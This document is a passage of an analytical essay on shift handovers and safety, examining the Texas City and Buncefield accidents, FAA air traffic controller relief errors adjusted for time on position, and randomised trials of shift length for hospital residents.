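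BP had no rule requiring its operations staff to communicate at shift change, and Ross treats this as a root cause. Such a rule would have given a supervisor something to enforce, though it would not by itself have kept the night operator on site. HSG48 lists deviations from normal working among the situations in which communication is most likely to fail, and a half-finished start-up is clearly such a deviation.

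Operators also misunderstood each other within the shift, which better handovers would not have prevented. Staff passed an instruction about where to send the raffinate by phone and radio, without writing it down. The operator at the control board and the operator outside understood it differently, so the first closed a control valve and the second opened the same valve by hand.

### Buncefield, December 2005

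Buncefield was a large fuel depot north of London. Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, a storage tank with a stuck level gauge overflowed, and the depot exploded and burned.

Pipelines from Humberside, Merseyside and Essex supplied the depot. Ross, who draws on the official report of 2011, says that the control room staff had control of, and ready information about, only one of the three. The depot's throughput had grown, so the staff had less room for error in receiving fuel, and commercial pressure and a lack of engineering support left them easily overloaded. The supervisors became confused about which tank was filling.

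John Wilkinson examined the handovers for HSE's investigation, and *Shift Handover After Buncefield* (Wilkinson and Lardner, 2013) reports his conclusions. Supervisors met face to face, usually for about ten minutes, with no set structure and no agreement on what they had to record. They had largely devised the log forms themselves, from local habit and some older documents. The pipeline log had no proper section for the busiest pipeline. Handovers concentrated on the pipeline that the oil company Total ran, at the expense of the two that another operator ran.

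Another weakness of the forms, according to Ross, was that they had space for the situation at the end of the shift but not for what had happened during it. When supervisors were short of time, they told their relief things instead of writing them down. They also tended to think about what the next shift would need and not about later shifts. So a change of tank mentioned aloud at one changeover could easily be forgotten by the next.

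On the night of the accident, everyone in the control room had the same mistaken picture of which pipeline was feeding which tank. Wilkinson found that wrong or incomplete pictures had already persisted through some earlier handovers. The 12-hour shift pattern may have contributed, because under it the same two people often hand the watch back and forth. This provides continuity, but if one gives the other a false picture in the evening, he may get it back unchanged in the morning. In two of the last four handovers before the explosion, the same supervisor handed over the watch and then received it back.

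The Buncefield supervisors shared a mental model, which the theory behind the guidance treats as the easy case, but their model was wrong. Read-back would only have confirmed the error. Wilkinson and Lardner suggest a better check for this situation, in which both operators go through the display screens together and compare them with what they believe. Buncefield had displays of tank levels and pipeline data, but nobody required supervisors to review them at handover. Such a review might have exposed the confusion over the pipelines, but it would have helped much less with the tank level, because that display depended on the gauge.

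The last four handovers had other warning signs. All four coincided with busy periods on the pipeline, and some with jobs that needed a supervisor's close attention for 30 to 40 minutes. One of the supervisors had worked shifts alone for only six weeks. On the Saturday, a single supervisor covered both the pipeline and the terminal, with a fairly new technician he had not worked with before. Fatigue probably made things worse. HSG48 reports that performance declines markedly after 12 hours at work, though the evidence for shorter shifts is less clear. Wilkinson found that other problems with fatigue and shift work at the depot added to the strain of the long shifts.

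Some of the communication failures at Buncefield happened outside shift handovers. Shift staff and managers did not pass each other key information about how the tank gauges were working and what maintenance they needed. A supervisor could have given his relief an excellent account of the night without the maintenance manager learning about the gauges. Buncefield supports Wilkinson and Lardner's view that the industry concentrates too much on the shift change and too little on these other conversations.

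### Why the existing guidance did not prevent them

HSE had no authority over a refinery in Texas, but people within BP knew about good handover practice. Stephen Adamson, who wrote about the new logs with Lardner and Miller, worked at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. Ten years later, BP still had no handover requirement for operations staff at Texas City. As an inspector in Britain, Wilkinson similarly found that companies with both onshore and offshore sites often failed to pass what they knew about handover from one to the other.

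Buncefield was within HSE's jurisdiction. Wilkinson and Lardner point out that relevant guidance had been available since 1989 and that other British plants had used it. The early version was mostly a question for managers, but the detailed advice had been out for more than six years before the explosion. It was only advice, however. HSE's *Managing shift work* (2006), a later guide, states that following it is "not compulsory" and leaves employers free to control the risk in other ways.

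Buncefield did some of what HSE asks for. Supervisors met face to face, used written logs as well as speech, and had plant displays available, and their 12-hour shifts kept down the number of handovers. But the depot had not decided which facts mattered, and HSE cannot make that decision from outside because it depends on the site. Somebody who understood the depot had to work out that every incoming supervisor needed to know which pipeline was feeding which tank and how much room was left in that tank.

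British air traffic controllers can use a short mnemonic, PRAWNS, because somebody first did such an analysis and worked out what a controller needs. It reminds them to cover barometric pressure, the runway in use, area sectors, the weather, non-standard information and the strips that record each flight.

The people at a handover also have little reason to spend longer on it. Someone who has worked for 12 hours wants to go home, and ABS, which sets standards for ships and offshore platforms, observes that the incoming team is often just as keen to start work. Ross adds that the incoming person can do little to improve the handover because he doesn't know what he hasn't been told. Managers have usually left and supervisors are busy, so hardly anyone watches, and practice drifts. Wilkinson found that the Buncefield supervisors were following the depot's normal practice, and no auditor could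 have told them they were falling short because there was no written standard to judge them against.

Wilkinson and Lardner conclude that industry needs to apply the guidance it has and doesn't need more guidance or research. This is fair for Buncefield, where a log that covered all three pipelines and a rule about using it would have made the depot safer. It is too strong as a general conclusion, because nobody had compared accidents at plants that follow the guidance with accidents at plants that don't. It is therefore unknown how much full compliance would help. The guidance is also weakest when two people agree on something false. Plants need a check for this that doesn't depend on either person, such as Sellafield's cut-offs.

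### The handovers nobody investigates

All these cases reached the literature because something went badly wrong. Investigators then examined the last few handovers and found faults in them. They had no reason to examine handovers at the same plant a month earlier, or at a similar plant that had no accident. Because of this selection, accident reports can show how a handover fails, but not how often handovers fail or how much a poor one adds to the risk.

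A little probability shows why. Call a handover flawed if it breaks some rule of good practice. Accident reports can at best give the share of accidents that followed a flawed handover. A plant manager wants to know something else, which is how much likelier an accident is after a flawed handover than after a sound one. The two are connected by

relative risk = (flawed ÷ sound, among handovers before accidents) / (flawed ÷ sound, among all handovers)

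Suppose nine out of ten accidents follow a flawed handover. If half of all handovers are flawed, flawed and sound handovers are equally common, so an accident is nine times as likely after a flawed one. If nine out of ten handovers are flawed, an accident is equally likely after either kind. The accident reports would look the same in both cases.

The refinery project provides rare evidence on the outcomes of handovers. Before changing anything, Adamson and colleagues checked 15 ordinary handovers against a list of safe behaviours, such as preparing beforehand, avoiding distractions and summing up at the end. None of the handovers included all of them. In a fifth, the observers saw no sign that the outgoing operator had collected information or made notes in advance, and only one person took notes while listening. Yet the observers found no evidence of a misunderstanding in any of the 15,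 and the refinery's management knew of no incident there in which handover had played a part.

By that standard almost every handover is flawed, so we should expect investigators to find flaws in the handovers before a disaster. The refinery's handovers took between 1 and 11 minutes. Buncefield's ten-minute handover would have been among the longer ones there, even though its length looks damning in an account of the accident.

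Fifteen handovers is a very small sample. The operators had volunteered and knew that someone was watching, so they may have taken more care than usual. Even if they hadn't, finding no misunderstandings in 15 handovers is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 18%. Even with only two changeovers a day at each of its 55 posts, the refinery would have had about 40,000 handovers a year. At that volume, a failure rate far too low for 15 observations to detect could still produce a serious misunderstanding every week.

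Some flaws are presumably much rarer than a missing summary. Few operators, for example, probably leave during a start-up before their relief arrives, as the night operator did at Texas City. A flaw that is rare in general but present before an accident deserves more suspicion than a common one. To say how much more, someone would have to count how often operators leave early without an accident following.

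Investigators may also miss handover problems. Ross suspects that these problems are under-reported because many investigators never look into communication in detail. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but he may well be right about minor incidents, which often aren't investigated at all. According to The Keil Centre, the review OTO 96 003 quantified how much handover errors contributed to incidents, but this evidence is also limited to cases in which something went wrong.

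Human Factors 101 cites studies that find more accidents around shift changes. These are somewhat better evidence, because they compare one part of the working day with another. But people who have just come on duty differ from people in mid-shift in other ways besides the handover. They may be half awake at six in the morning, or starting the riskiest job of the day.

Ordinary records could help fill the gap. Ross describes a 1996 study in which a researcher collected a week of log books and handover reports from an offshore oil platform. They contained 15 minor incidents, as well as some small human errors, such as a valve closed by mistake. Few events of this kind reached any other reporting system. Counting them over many weeks and comparing the totals with the number of shift changes could begin to show how often things go wrong. The counts would still omit anything nobody wrote down,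 such as the missing valve on Piper Alpha.

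## Air traffic control: errors soon after taking over a position

Air traffic control, unlike Buncefield or Texas City, has records of handovers that went well. Controllers sign on when they take over a position and sign off when they leave it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, keeps a database of their errors. Researchers can use both sets of records to check whether errors are more likely just after a handover.

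### Spells on position

Most of the evidence comes from en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. Each centre divides its airspace into sectors. A radar controller talks to the pilots in a sector and is mainly responsible for keeping their aircraft apart. In busy periods, a radar associate may manage the flight data, and a tracker may help pass aircraft to the next sector. Each of these jobs is a position. Supervisors split sectors when traffic builds up and combine them when it falls.

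A controller's shift of 8 or 10 hours consists of much shorter spells on position, with breaks in between. *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, 2012) uses the 2006 sign-on records of six busy centres, where controllers worked 1,397,206 spells averaging 55 minutes, or about 640 spells a day at each centre. Almost two-thirds of the spells lasted an hour or less, nearly one in ten ended within ten minutes, and 3% lasted more than two hours. The FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014), which governs the changeover, sets no maximum length for a spell, so any limit must come from other rules or the roster.

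### How one controller relieves another

The FAA calls this kind of handover a position relief. It introduced a standard procedure because controllers briefed each other in different ways and often forgot things, especially when they relied on memory. The 2014 edition has four stages:

| Stage | Incoming controller | Outgoing controller | Who holds the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | Reads the status displays against a checklist, listens to the radio, matches the traffic to the flight data, then says the briefing can begin | Carries on working | Outgoing |
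| Spoken briefing | Asks questions until the situation is clear | Explains the traffic, anything abnormal that is not on the displays, and the communication status of every known aircraft; answers every question | Outgoing |
| Transfer | States or otherwise indicates that he or she has taken responsibility | Releases the position and notes the time | Passes to incoming |
| Review | Checks and updates the information, and checks the equipment | Goes back over the checklist and notes, reports any omissions, gets help if the newcomer needs it, then signs the newcomer on | Incoming |

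The incoming controller must settle any open questions before accepting the position. The two controllers share responsibility for the briefing equally. The outgoing controller must make it complete and accurate, and the incoming controller must make sure it happens and be satisfied with it. The incoming controller can't easily tell what a briefing has left out, but the preview at least provides something to compare it with. Supervisors at Buncefield had similar displays but no duty to go through them at handover.

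The spoken part covers many open items, including aircraft in holding patterns, aircraft that another sector has accepted but that have not yet left this one, and aircraft with permission to take off that are still on the ground (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, *En Route Operational Errors*, 2008). A controller taking over could watch the radar for a long time without learning about an aircraft on the ground. The FAA changed the procedure in 2011 after several losses of communication with aircraft (FAA, *Document Change Proposal/Briefing Sheet*, 2011), and the item on communication status presumably comes from that change.

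The latest revision, in the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026), took effect on 9 July 2026. Its only listed change to the procedure requires controllers to refer to their facility's relief checklist, on paper or on a screen, during the briefing. The summary in the FAA's *Explanation of Changes* describes a stricter requirement, that controllers display the checklist during all phases of the briefing.

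In the review stage, the incoming controller is in charge while the outgoing controller is still there to correct mistakes. The plants in the earlier cases had no such period. However, Bailey and colleagues report that the outgoing controller usually watches for less than 30 seconds.

### The error record

The FAA uses "operational error" mainly to mean a failure to keep aircraft far enough apart. En route, controllers commonly have to keep them 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Few errors come close to a collision. Bailey examined 1,293 en route errors from May 2001 to May 2003, and 15 were in the most serious category, in which the aircraft kept less than 34% of the required separation.

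FAA researchers have found for decades that controllers' errors cluster soon after they take over a position. Delia Rocco (1999), in *The Role of Shiftwork and Fatigue in Air Traffic Control Operational Errors*, analysed 3,222 error records from 1988 to March 1994, including cases in which an aircraft entered another controller's airspace without permission. The records came from en route centres and from the radar facilities that handle aircraft approaching and leaving airports. Nearly half of the errors occurred within 30 minutes of the controller taking the position, usually after a break.

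Later researchers used ten-minute intervals. A 2005 study by Lowry and colleagues at the research organisation MITRE, as summarised by Bailey and colleagues, found 15% to 18% of errors in each of the first three intervals. Results were similar for en route centres, approach facilities and control towers. *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature* (Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues, 2006), which covered work from 1960 to 2004, found a relatively high share of errors in the first ten minutes at all three types of facility and at all times of day. Bailey and colleagues saw the same pattern in en route errors from June 2001 to June 2004.

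The relief briefing seemed the likely cause. The FAA repeatedly tried to improve it, but errors remained more common in the first ten minutes than in any other interval. Nobody had published an evaluation of those efforts, so it was unclear whether they had failed or had been aimed at the wrong problem.

### Allowing for exposure

Every spell includes the first ten minutes, but only some last more than an hour. Controllers therefore have more opportunities to make errors in the early intervals, and a simple count will show more errors there even if the risk never changes.

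Suppose a small centre logs 1,000 spells in a month, of which 500 last ten minutes, 300 last twenty and 200 last thirty. Suppose also that a controller has a 1% chance of making an error in any ten minutes, regardless of time already spent on position. (The real risk is far lower.) All 1,000 spells include a first ten minutes, so we expect 10 errors there. Only 500 include a second ten minutes, which gives 5 errors, and 200 include a third, which gives 2. Ten of the 17 errors, or 59%, fall in the first ten minutes. Someone who saw only the 17 error reports might well conclude that the relief briefings were bad.

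To correct for this, we divide by the number of controllers who were still there to make an error:

risk in an interval = errors in the interval / spells that lasted into the interval

Lowry and colleagues, and Bailey and colleagues in 2008, knew they needed the second number but could not get it, because agreements between the FAA and its workforce prevented the release of sign-on records for periods without errors, even for research. Bailey eventually obtained the 2006 records and matched them with 290 errors by radar controllers at the same six centres. The table gives his counts, with the intervals after 80 minutes combined. The last column, calculated from his figures, gives the number of errors we would expect if the risk were constant.

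| Minutes on position | Spells that lasted into the interval | Errors | Errors expected at constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,397,206 | 52 | 51 |
| 10–20 | 1,263,945 | 43 | 46 |
| 20–30 | 1,158,270 | 50 | 42 |
| 30–40 | 1,035,214 | 36 | 38 |
| 40–50 | 874,583 | 25 | 32 |
| 50–60 | 681,312 | 24 | 25 |
| 60–70 | 510,628 | 26 | 19 |
| 70–80 | 372,515 | 15 | 14 |
| Over 80 | 257,452 | 19 | 23 |

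A constant risk would produce almost exactly the same early cluster. It predicts that 48% of errors fall in the first 30 minutes, and half did, much as Delia Rocco had found. The other variation between intervals is no larger than chance would explain (a chi-squared test on Bailey's original 13 intervals gives 9.3 with 12 degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.7). There is also no clear rise late in the spell, although the vigilance decrement might lead us to expect one.

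Bailey thought controllers might be somewhat vulnerable early on but were most vulnerable after a longer time on position. He suggested that mental fatigue might explain the peak after an hour, but warned that the data were too thin to establish this. Another peak, between 110 and 120 minutes, consists of four errors.

He also estimated that 27% of the errors in the first ten minutes might be due to the relief, but this figure comes from rounding. He compared a risk of 4 per 100,000 in the first interval with 3 per 100,000 in the second, when the unrounded risks are 3.7 and 3.4. With the unrounded risks, the same calculation gives about 9%, or four or five errors, a difference that could easily be chance. His statement that a controller has a 4 in 100,000 chance of an error at each sign-on is also wrong, because that is the risk for each ten-minute interval. The risk over a whole spell is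 about 21 in 100,000.

This is the best evidence so far that people can divide a watch into short spells without adding many errors at each handover, but it has limits. Only 52 errors occurred in the first ten minutes, so the true risk in that interval could be anywhere from about a quarter lower to more than a third higher than in the rest of the spell. Bailey also measured risk per minute, not per aircraft. Bailey and colleagues found that controllers usually relieve each other when traffic is fairly light, so the first few minutes may be easier than later ones. If so, controllers who have just taken over could be making more errors per aircraft without making more per minute. All six centres were also using the relief procedure, so the figures can't show what would happen without it.

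The result weakens Bailey and colleagues' suggestion to avoid unnecessary reliefs when the outgoing controller has been on position for ten minutes or less. Fewer reliefs would mean fewer spells, and so fewer errors in the first ten minutes of a spell. But the traffic would need the same total time on position, so if the risk is constant, the same number of errors would occur, with more of them later in longer spells.

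### How few errors reviewers could tie to the briefing

Bad briefings could still cause some errors even if the overall risk is flat. Bailey and colleagues looked for such cases among 1,965 en route errors from the three years they studied. Investigators had marked the relief briefing as a cause in 455 of these, or 23%. The form also had a field for what had gone wrong with the briefing, but investigators had filled it in for only 30 cases.

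Eight specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience in air traffic control, then read the written accounts. Only 74 of the 455 accounts mentioned the briefing. After this search, the researchers had some detail about the briefing's role in 37 errors, less than 2% of the full set.

The 455 can't all be treated as briefing errors. They were spread across the spell much like other errors, and 15 happened more than 90 minutes after the controller had signed on. The specialists said investigators often recorded any departure from procedure, such as not using the checklist, even when it had nothing to do with the error. Local managers saw little benefit in filling in the database carefully, and controllers who feared punishment had reason not to explain what they had been thinking.

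The 37 documented cases look more like real handover failures. About half happened in the first ten minutes and another fifth in the next ten. These cases are too few to conflict with Bailey's later result. If the first ten minutes accounted for 15% to 18% of all errors, as Lowry and colleagues found, at least 295 errors happened in that interval over the three years. About 19 of them, roughly 6%, were documented briefing errors. An effect of that size would have been too small to detect in the 2006 data. Poor reporting may have hidden more briefing errors, though nobody knows how many.

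### Replacing a controller and helping an overloaded one

The 74 accounts that mentioned the briefing described two different situations. In 61, one controller had replaced another, usually to give the other a break, or had taken over additional positions or sectors. Bailey and colleagues call this replacement. Controllers could rush it, but the accounts mentioned no outside pressure to do so. Of the 61 errors in these accounts, 27 came in the first ten minutes and 10 in the next ten.

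In the other 13, a controller was getting too much traffic and colleagues came to help by taking over part of the job or part of the sector. The radar controller kept working, and everyone was in a hurry. Typically the controller had asked for help too late, or the supervisor had been slow to respond. Only 2 of these errors happened in the first ten minutes, and most happened between 20 and 50 minutes. This is probably because the time was usually counted from when the overloaded controller first sat down, and a sector takes a while to become too busy.

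The FAA tells controllers not to rush a relief. This is reasonable advice for someone going on a break but hard to follow when a sector's traffic is about to exceed what one person can handle. Bailey and colleagues argue that the procedure should cover overload directly, and that researchers know little about what controllers are thinking during either kind of relief. For an overloaded controller, a more useful rule may be to ask for help earlier, while there is still time to explain the traffic.

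### Missing information and an unfinished picture

Bailey and colleagues concluded that the relief checklist follows sound principles but is not sufficient. Investigators can tell from the recording of a briefing whether the outgoing controller covered every item, but not whether the incoming controller understood how the traffic would develop.

Controllers call this understanding "the picture". Bailey and colleagues describe it with an idealised model from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. The newcomer first recalls what the sector normally looks like, then updates this from the status displays, the radar and the briefing. Next, the newcomer works out the outgoing controller's plan and projects it forward to look for conflicts, and only then forms a new plan. Someone who knows the sector well may skip the middle steps and rely on a general feel for it. This is dangerous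 because the outgoing controller's plan may depend on an action that is still to come, such as turning a particular aircraft within ten minutes.

Two of the documented errors show the difference between this problem and missing information. In one, two sectors had just been combined, and the outgoing controller had not noticed that he had failed to transfer an aircraft's radar identification. He therefore left this out of the briefing, and the error followed 31 minutes after the incoming controller took over. In the other, the incoming controller received the relevant information but did not project where the aircraft would go, and the aircraft came too close to each other 11 minutes after the handover.

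In the small set of documented cases, incomplete briefings were about as common as incoming controllers not using what they had heard, and some errors had more than one cause. In the first ten minutes after the handover, nine errors involved unused information and five involved an incomplete briefing. In the next ten minutes, two involved unused information and four involved an incomplete briefing. This order makes some sense, because a controller without a good picture of the traffic is in difficulty at once, while a missing fact does no harm until the traffic makes it relevant. With so few cases, however, the pattern may be due to chance.

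The researchers also tried to measure the picture indirectly, using investigators' records of whether a controller failed to detect something on the radar display, to understand it or to project what would happen next. Investigators had marked at least one of these failures in 70% of the errors they linked to the briefing, but also in 70% of all 1,965 errors. The comparison therefore gives no sign that controllers were especially likely to misread the radar after a poor relief. Either the picture is no worse in those cases or, more likely, the forms are too crude to measure it.

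The two problems need different remedies. A checklist, written note or up-to-date status display can supply a missing fact, as a log entry about the missing valve could have done on Piper Alpha. A controller needs time with the live traffic to build a picture of it, and the preview stage provides some of that time before the newcomer has to make decisions. An AI episode that begins after its predecessor has stopped has no such preview unless its designers add one, and longer notes would not be an exact substitute.

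The time a newcomer needs depends on the person and the traffic, so the FAA leaves it to the two controllers to judge. Bailey and colleagues point out that controllers who have not prepared well enough may not realise it. They suggest practice in a simulator, where controllers could see how a hurried relief affects their own performance. They would also like investigators to establish whether a newcomer forgot information from the briefing or never thought through what it meant. Memory training might help with forgetting, but it would not help a controller who remembered the whole briefing without working out that two of the aircraft were going to meet.

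## Trials of shorter shifts for hospital doctors

Air traffic controllers hand over after about an hour, long before they miss any sleep, but doctors in American teaching hospitals have often stayed on duty for 24 hours or more. Shorter shifts should prevent some of the doctors' errors from fatigue, but the extra handovers should cause some errors of their own. Researchers have tested which effect is larger by assigning schedules or rules at random. In these trials they also count the shifts on which nothing went wrong, which accident investigators rarely do.

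Most of the trials concern residents, qualified doctors who are training in a specialty. Americans call first-year residents interns.

### The trade-off as a formula

Suppose a doctor starts a shift making a errors per hour, and the rate rises by b with every further hour at work. After t hours the rate is a + bt, so the errors over a shift of T hours add up to aT + bT²/2. Suppose also that each handover adds c errors. Dividing the total by the length of the shift gives

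average errors per hour = a + bT/2 + c/T

The middle term grows with T because a longer shift contains more tired hours. The last term shrinks because handovers come less often. The average is lowest where the two effects balance, at

best shift length = √(2c/b)

For illustration, if b is 0.01 and c is 0.32 (both invented values), the best length is √64, or 8 hours.

| Shift length (hours) | From fatigue, bT/2 | From handovers, c/T | Total above a |
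|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| 12 | 0.060 | 0.027 | 0.087 |
| 16 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| 24 | 0.120 | 0.013 | 0.133 |

Shifts of 4 and 16 hours do equally badly, for opposite reasons. The curve is fairly flat near its lowest point. If a is 0.1, the overall rate is 0.18 errors per hour with 8-hour shifts and 0.20 with 4-hour or 16-hour shifts. A trial would have to cover very many shifts to detect that difference.

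The hospital trials compared shifts well above 8 hours. For any two lengths T₁ and T₂, the longer one has the lower error rate only if c is greater than bT₁T₂/2. For 16 and 24 hours, c must exceed 192b, so one handover would have to add as many errors as the extra risk of the 24th hour would add over eight hours of work. With the invented b, c would have to be above 1.92, six times the value in the example.

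The most doubtful assumption in this analysis is that c is fixed. After a longer shift, the outgoing doctor has more to explain and is more tired. If part of c grows in proportion to T, that part adds the same amount per hour at every shift length, so only the rest of c affects which length is best. A manager who put all of c into the formula would choose shifts that were too long. The value of c probably also rises with workload, since a doctor with nine patients has more to hand over than a doctor with six.

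The formula also applies only if *a* stays constant, so shortening the shifts must leave each doctor with the same number of patients. In the example, going from 24 hours to 16 reduces errors by 0.033 per hour, and an equal increase in *a* would cancel the gain.

Finally, the formula treats every shift as starting with a rested doctor and every hour as equally tiring. The second assumption is probably wrong for very long shifts. In *Effect of intern's consecutive work hours on safety, medical education and professionalism*, Landrigan, Lockley and Czeisler cite research in which performance deteriorates rapidly after 16 hours awake. A 24-hour shift would then be worse than a straight line fitted to the first 16 hours would predict.

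### Four trials and a changing rule

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) sets the working rules for American residents. In 2003 it limited shifts to 24 hours, with up to 6 more for specific duties. In 2008 the National Academy of Medicine recommended a maximum of 16 hours without sleep, and in 2011 the ACGME applied that limit to interns only. In 2017 it again allowed interns to work 24 to 28 hours.

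Four randomised trials bear most directly on this argument:

| Trial | Setting | Comparison | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landrigan and colleagues, 2004 | Interns in intensive care | Frequent shifts of 24 hours or more against a 16-hour maximum | Serious medical errors | 36% more errors with the long shifts |
| FIRST, 2016 | 117 surgical programmes, 138,691 patients | Flexible rules against the 2011 rules | Death or serious complication within 30 days | 9.1% flexible, 9.0% standard; odds ratio 0.96 (92% interval 0.87 to 1.06) |
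| iCOMPARE, 2019 | 63 internal-medicine programmes | Flexible rules against the 2011 rules | Change in deaths within 30 days | Fell 0.1 points under flexible rules, 0.5 under standard |
| ROSTERS, 2020 | Six paediatric intensive care units, 7,099 admissions | Schedules with shifts of 24 hours or more against a 16-hour maximum | Serious medical errors by residents | 53% more errors with the short shifts (95% interval 37% to 72%) |

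Landrigan led both the first trial and the last, and the two reached opposite results. Doctors made 26% fewer serious errors on the short schedule than on the long one in 2004, and 53% more in 2020.

### The 2004 trial

The 2004 trial is the clearest evidence for shorter shifts. Interns worked either a traditional schedule with frequent shifts of 24 hours or more, or a schedule that rotated them through day and night shifts of at most 16 hours. Landrigan, Lockley and Czeisler report in their letter that interns' attentional failures on the traditional schedule doubled after more than 16 hours at work, which may help explain the trial's result.

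One objection was that interns on the traditional schedule might have had more chances to make errors because they saw more admissions and patient-days. Milbrandt, Sarani and Alarcon withdrew this objection in *Authors' response*. They had wrongly assumed that both schedules ran for the same number of days.

On the short schedule, the hospital also rostered four doctors instead of three, to keep the daily workload the same while each doctor worked fewer hours (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*). The trial therefore came close to holding *a* constant, as the formula requires. Safety improved even though handovers became more frequent.

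### FIRST and iCOMPARE: trials of rules

FIRST and iCOMPARE were much larger, but they tested sets of rules rather than particular schedules. The investigators assigned whole training programmes to a set of rules and let the programmes write their own schedules. *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, the published plan for iCOMPARE, says the flexible rules relaxed the limits on the length of an intern's shift and the time off between shifts. Other limits applied to everyone. Aequanimitas' *Closure on the Duty Hours Debate?* (2019), a column by an iCOMPARE investigator in a Johns Hopkins newsletter, lists them as an 80-hour week, one day off in seven, and overnight call no more often than every third night.

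Programmes under the flexible rules could use 28-hour shifts but did not have to. According to Hopkins and Secrest (2019), in *iCOMPARE, what value does it add to resident duty-hour discussions?*, few did, and interns in the two groups worked virtually the same hours. The sleep study within iCOMPARE found no difference between the groups in chronic sleep loss, sleepiness or alertness. If the interns were about equally tired, we would expect their patients to do about equally well.

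Both trials were designed to test noninferiority, meaning whether the data ruled out harm larger than a margin the investigators had chosen in advance. A treatment can pass such a test and still be worse by less than that margin.

FIRST passed easily, with practically the same rates of death or serious complications in both groups, as HealthDay's *Flexible duty hour policies don't harm patient outcomes* also reports. However, we may learn little about interns from this outcome. Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues point out that most first-year surgical residents spend only a minority of their time in the operating room, which limits how much their fatigue can affect surgical complications.

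iCOMPARE used a noninferiority margin of one percentage point. Deaths within 30 days went from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard ones, a difference of about 0.4 points in favour of the shorter shifts that could easily be chance. The upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval was 0.93 points, just under the margin, so the flexible rules met the noninferiority criterion for deaths. They did not meet it for two secondary outcomes, readmission within 30 days and prolonged hospital stays.

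Landrigan and Czeisler (2019), in *Patient Safety under Flexible and Standard Duty-Hour Rules*, called the margin unreasonable. It would have allowed mortality to rise from 12.5% to 13.5%. Most of these patients die of their illness whatever schedule their doctors work, and even on the highest estimates, errors account for fewer than a quarter of the deaths. The share of patients dying because of an error would then rise from about 3% to about 4%, an increase of a third.

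The objection becomes stronger if errors cause fewer deaths than that. Suppose errors cause one death in ten, so that 1.25% of patients die from them, and long shifts increase those deaths by 36%, as much as they increased serious errors in the 2004 trial. Total mortality would then rise by 0.45 percentage points, less than half the margin. So iCOMPARE could have passed its test even if the 2004 result applied fully to its patients. Landrigan and Czeisler are hardly neutral, since they ran the 2004 trial, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

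Hopkins and Secrest make a similar complaint more dramatically, calculating that the margin amounts to 2,646 additional deaths among the trial's patients. That is the harm the investigators wanted to be able to rule out, not harm they observed. A better point is that senior residents, supervising physicians, pharmacists and nurses check an intern's orders and catch many mistakes before anyone dies, so mortality measures the whole hospital's performance more than the intern's. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* (2014) gives the opposite warning about trials that count errors, since an error without clinical consequences is not the same as harm to a patient. Intensive care trials can detect smaller effects, but it is less clear how much those effects matter.

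The FIRST investigators had already defended their approach when Landrigan and Czeisler wrote. *External validity is also an ethical consideration in cluster-randomised trials* (Bilimoria, Chung and Hedges, 2019) quotes the trial's statistical plan, which described FIRST from the start as a policy evaluation intended to inform regulation. This is a fair defence of the design, because the ACGME had to choose a rule and needed to know what programmes would do with the freedom to schedule longer shifts. But it doesn't make FIRST or iCOMPARE good evidence about what happens to patients when a doctor works for 28 hours. The rules now allow a programme to put most of its interns on such shifts, and neither trial tested that.

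The Johns Hopkins column expressed hope that iCOMPARE would move the debate beyond specific shift lengths. The results suggest that, within an 80-hour week, a 16-hour limit for interns makes no large difference to mortality, but they don't rule out a smaller difference that many patients would care about.

### ROSTERS: more sleep and more errors

The schedules compared in ROSTERS differed much more. The trial ran from July 2013 to March 2017 in six American paediatric intensive care units whose residents were in their second year or above. Each unit used one schedule for a year and the other for the next year, in random order. Staff had four months to get used to each schedule, and the investigators then collected data for eight months. They could therefore compare each unit with itself at the same time of year.

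On the long schedule, residents stayed overnight every fourth or fifth night. On the short one, they typically worked a night shift, had about 24 hours off and then worked two or three day shifts. Doctors trained as observers followed the residents around the clock for 72,102 hours, while nurses checked patients' charts. Two other doctors classified each suspected incident without knowing which hospital or schedule it came from. An error counted as serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so.

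The short schedule reduced fatigue, as intended. Average working time fell from 68.4 to 61.9 hours a week, and sleep rose from 49.1 to 52.9 hours a week. The share of days with less than four hours of sleep fell from 25% to 9%. Doctors also did better on tests of alertness and reaction.

Serious errors by residents nevertheless rose from 79.0 to 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days, a raw increase of 23%. The 53% figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between hospitals and between the two periods. In the same kind of model, errors by everyone in the unit, including staff whose hours had not changed, rose by 56% (95% interval 43% to 71%).

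Landrigan and his co-authors had expected a decrease. One weakness is that the observers knew which schedule each resident was working, but if they shared that expectation, any bias probably made the increase look smaller.

The average combines very different results from the six hospitals. Residents at three of them made serious errors more often on the short schedule, with relative risks of 1.51, 2.38 and 5.90. Two hospitals showed no significant difference. At the sixth, the relative risk was 0.24, a fall of about three-quarters. The interval around the overall result mainly describes uncertainty about these six hospitals. With effects this varied, six others might have produced quite a different average.

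### More patients for each doctor

Workload is the most likely explanation for the increase. Each resident had an average of 6.7 patients on the long schedule and 8.8 on the short one, a rise of 31%. Landrigan and his co-authors cite evidence that safety may decline when an intensive care doctor has more than seven patients a day. Weekly hours fell by about 10%, which would account for only part of the extra workload. Each hospital decided how to staff the new schedule, and there was no general equivalent of the fourth doctor in the 2004 trial.

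The pattern across hospitals fits this explanation. The three hospitals that got worse already had the most patients per resident on the long schedule, and the one that improved had the fewest. However, the investigators looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and there were just six hospitals.

They also tried to remove the effect of workload statistically, with three versions of the same adjustment:

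| How the model treated patients per resident | Relative risk of a serious error on the short schedule |
|---|---|
| As a continuous number | 0.54 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.85) |
| In four groups | 0.74 |
| In three groups | 1.32 |

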